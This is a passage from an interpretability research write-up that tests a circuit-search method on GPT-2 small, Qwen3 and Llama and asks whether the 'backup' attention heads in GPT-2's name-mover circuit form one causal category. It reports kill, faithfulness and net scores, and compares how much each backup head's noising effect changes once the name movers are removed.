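*Slaying the Hydra* tests this search on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three measures. Faithfulness is how much of the model's performance the circuit preserves by itself. "Kill" is the damage to the task when the circuit is removed, and "net" is that damage minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives average scores, weighted toward small circuits.

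| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| New search, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the search is hardly better than noising one head at a time, although it runs four to seven times faster on Llama. The single settings chosen for the three models also pin no witnesses, so the scores in the first row are evidence for testing sets of heads together, not for pinning.

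Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. The estimated drops were only about 0.6 times their statistical uncertainty, so they are weak evidence that pinning does harm. On Qwen3, pinning clearly lowered faithfulness and probably lowered kill, but the settings with the best net scores on all five tasks used it.

One likely reason for the lower scores is that pinning everything also blocks ordinary indirect effects. In the toy network, the inputs affect Y only through H. Pinning H at its actual value of 0 keeps Y at 1 even when both inputs are 0, so neither input appears to matter. Similarly, an S-inhibition head works by redirecting the attention of the name movers, so pinning them removes much of its effect.

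The evaluation may also put pinning at a disadvantage. *Slaying the Hydra* lets the heads outside a finished circuit respond when it scores that circuit. A ranking that puts the name movers first may describe an ordinary run well but do badly on the kill measure, because the backups take over once the name movers are removed. The list needs to include the backups if an engineer wants to disable a behaviour, but it can leave out dormant heads if the question is which heads produced "Mary" on an ordinary run.

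### Is "backup" one category?

Calling a head a backup suggests that it is inactive until the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring each backup head's noising effect before and after removing all three name movers. The descriptions in the table come from Wang and colleagues.

| Head | Description | Noising effect, name movers present | Noising effect, name movers removed |
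|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its score | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names and copies both | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names and copies both | 0.05 | 0.11 |
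| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its score | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are there. Their denoising effects are larger than their noising effects, which suggests redundancy, but it must be with some part of the model other than the name movers. If these heads were redundant with the name movers, their noising effects should have grown when the name movers were removed.

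Among the eight backup heads, the largest changes are in two that do not look like name movers. Head 11.2 goes from hurting the task to helping it, and head 10.2 becomes six times as important. Together they account for about 80% of the eight heads' total increase. Head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover rather than a backup, changes even more than 11.2.

The order of the layers also limits which heads can be backups in the sense of preemption. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so removing 9.6 or 9.9 cannot change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Removing 10.0 cannot change them either, because it runs later. Removing the name movers can therefore change how much those outputs matter only through later computation. Unlike Q in the preemption network, 9.0 and 9.7 cannot be suppressed by the name movers and then activated by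 their removal.

"Backup" thus covers at least two causal structures. Some heads work alongside the name movers on every run, while others change their contribution when the name movers are removed. Pinning witnesses helps with the second kind. A researcher can find the first kind by denoising or by removing several heads together.

Whether a head counts as a backup may still depend on how the experimenter removes the name movers. Wang and colleagues used averages over three-name prompts and measured only each head's direct effect on the logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a single three-name prompt and measured the total effect. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero and measured changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A head could respond to one of these interventions and not to another, so researchers who call a head a backup should specify how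 they removed the primary heads and which effect they measured.
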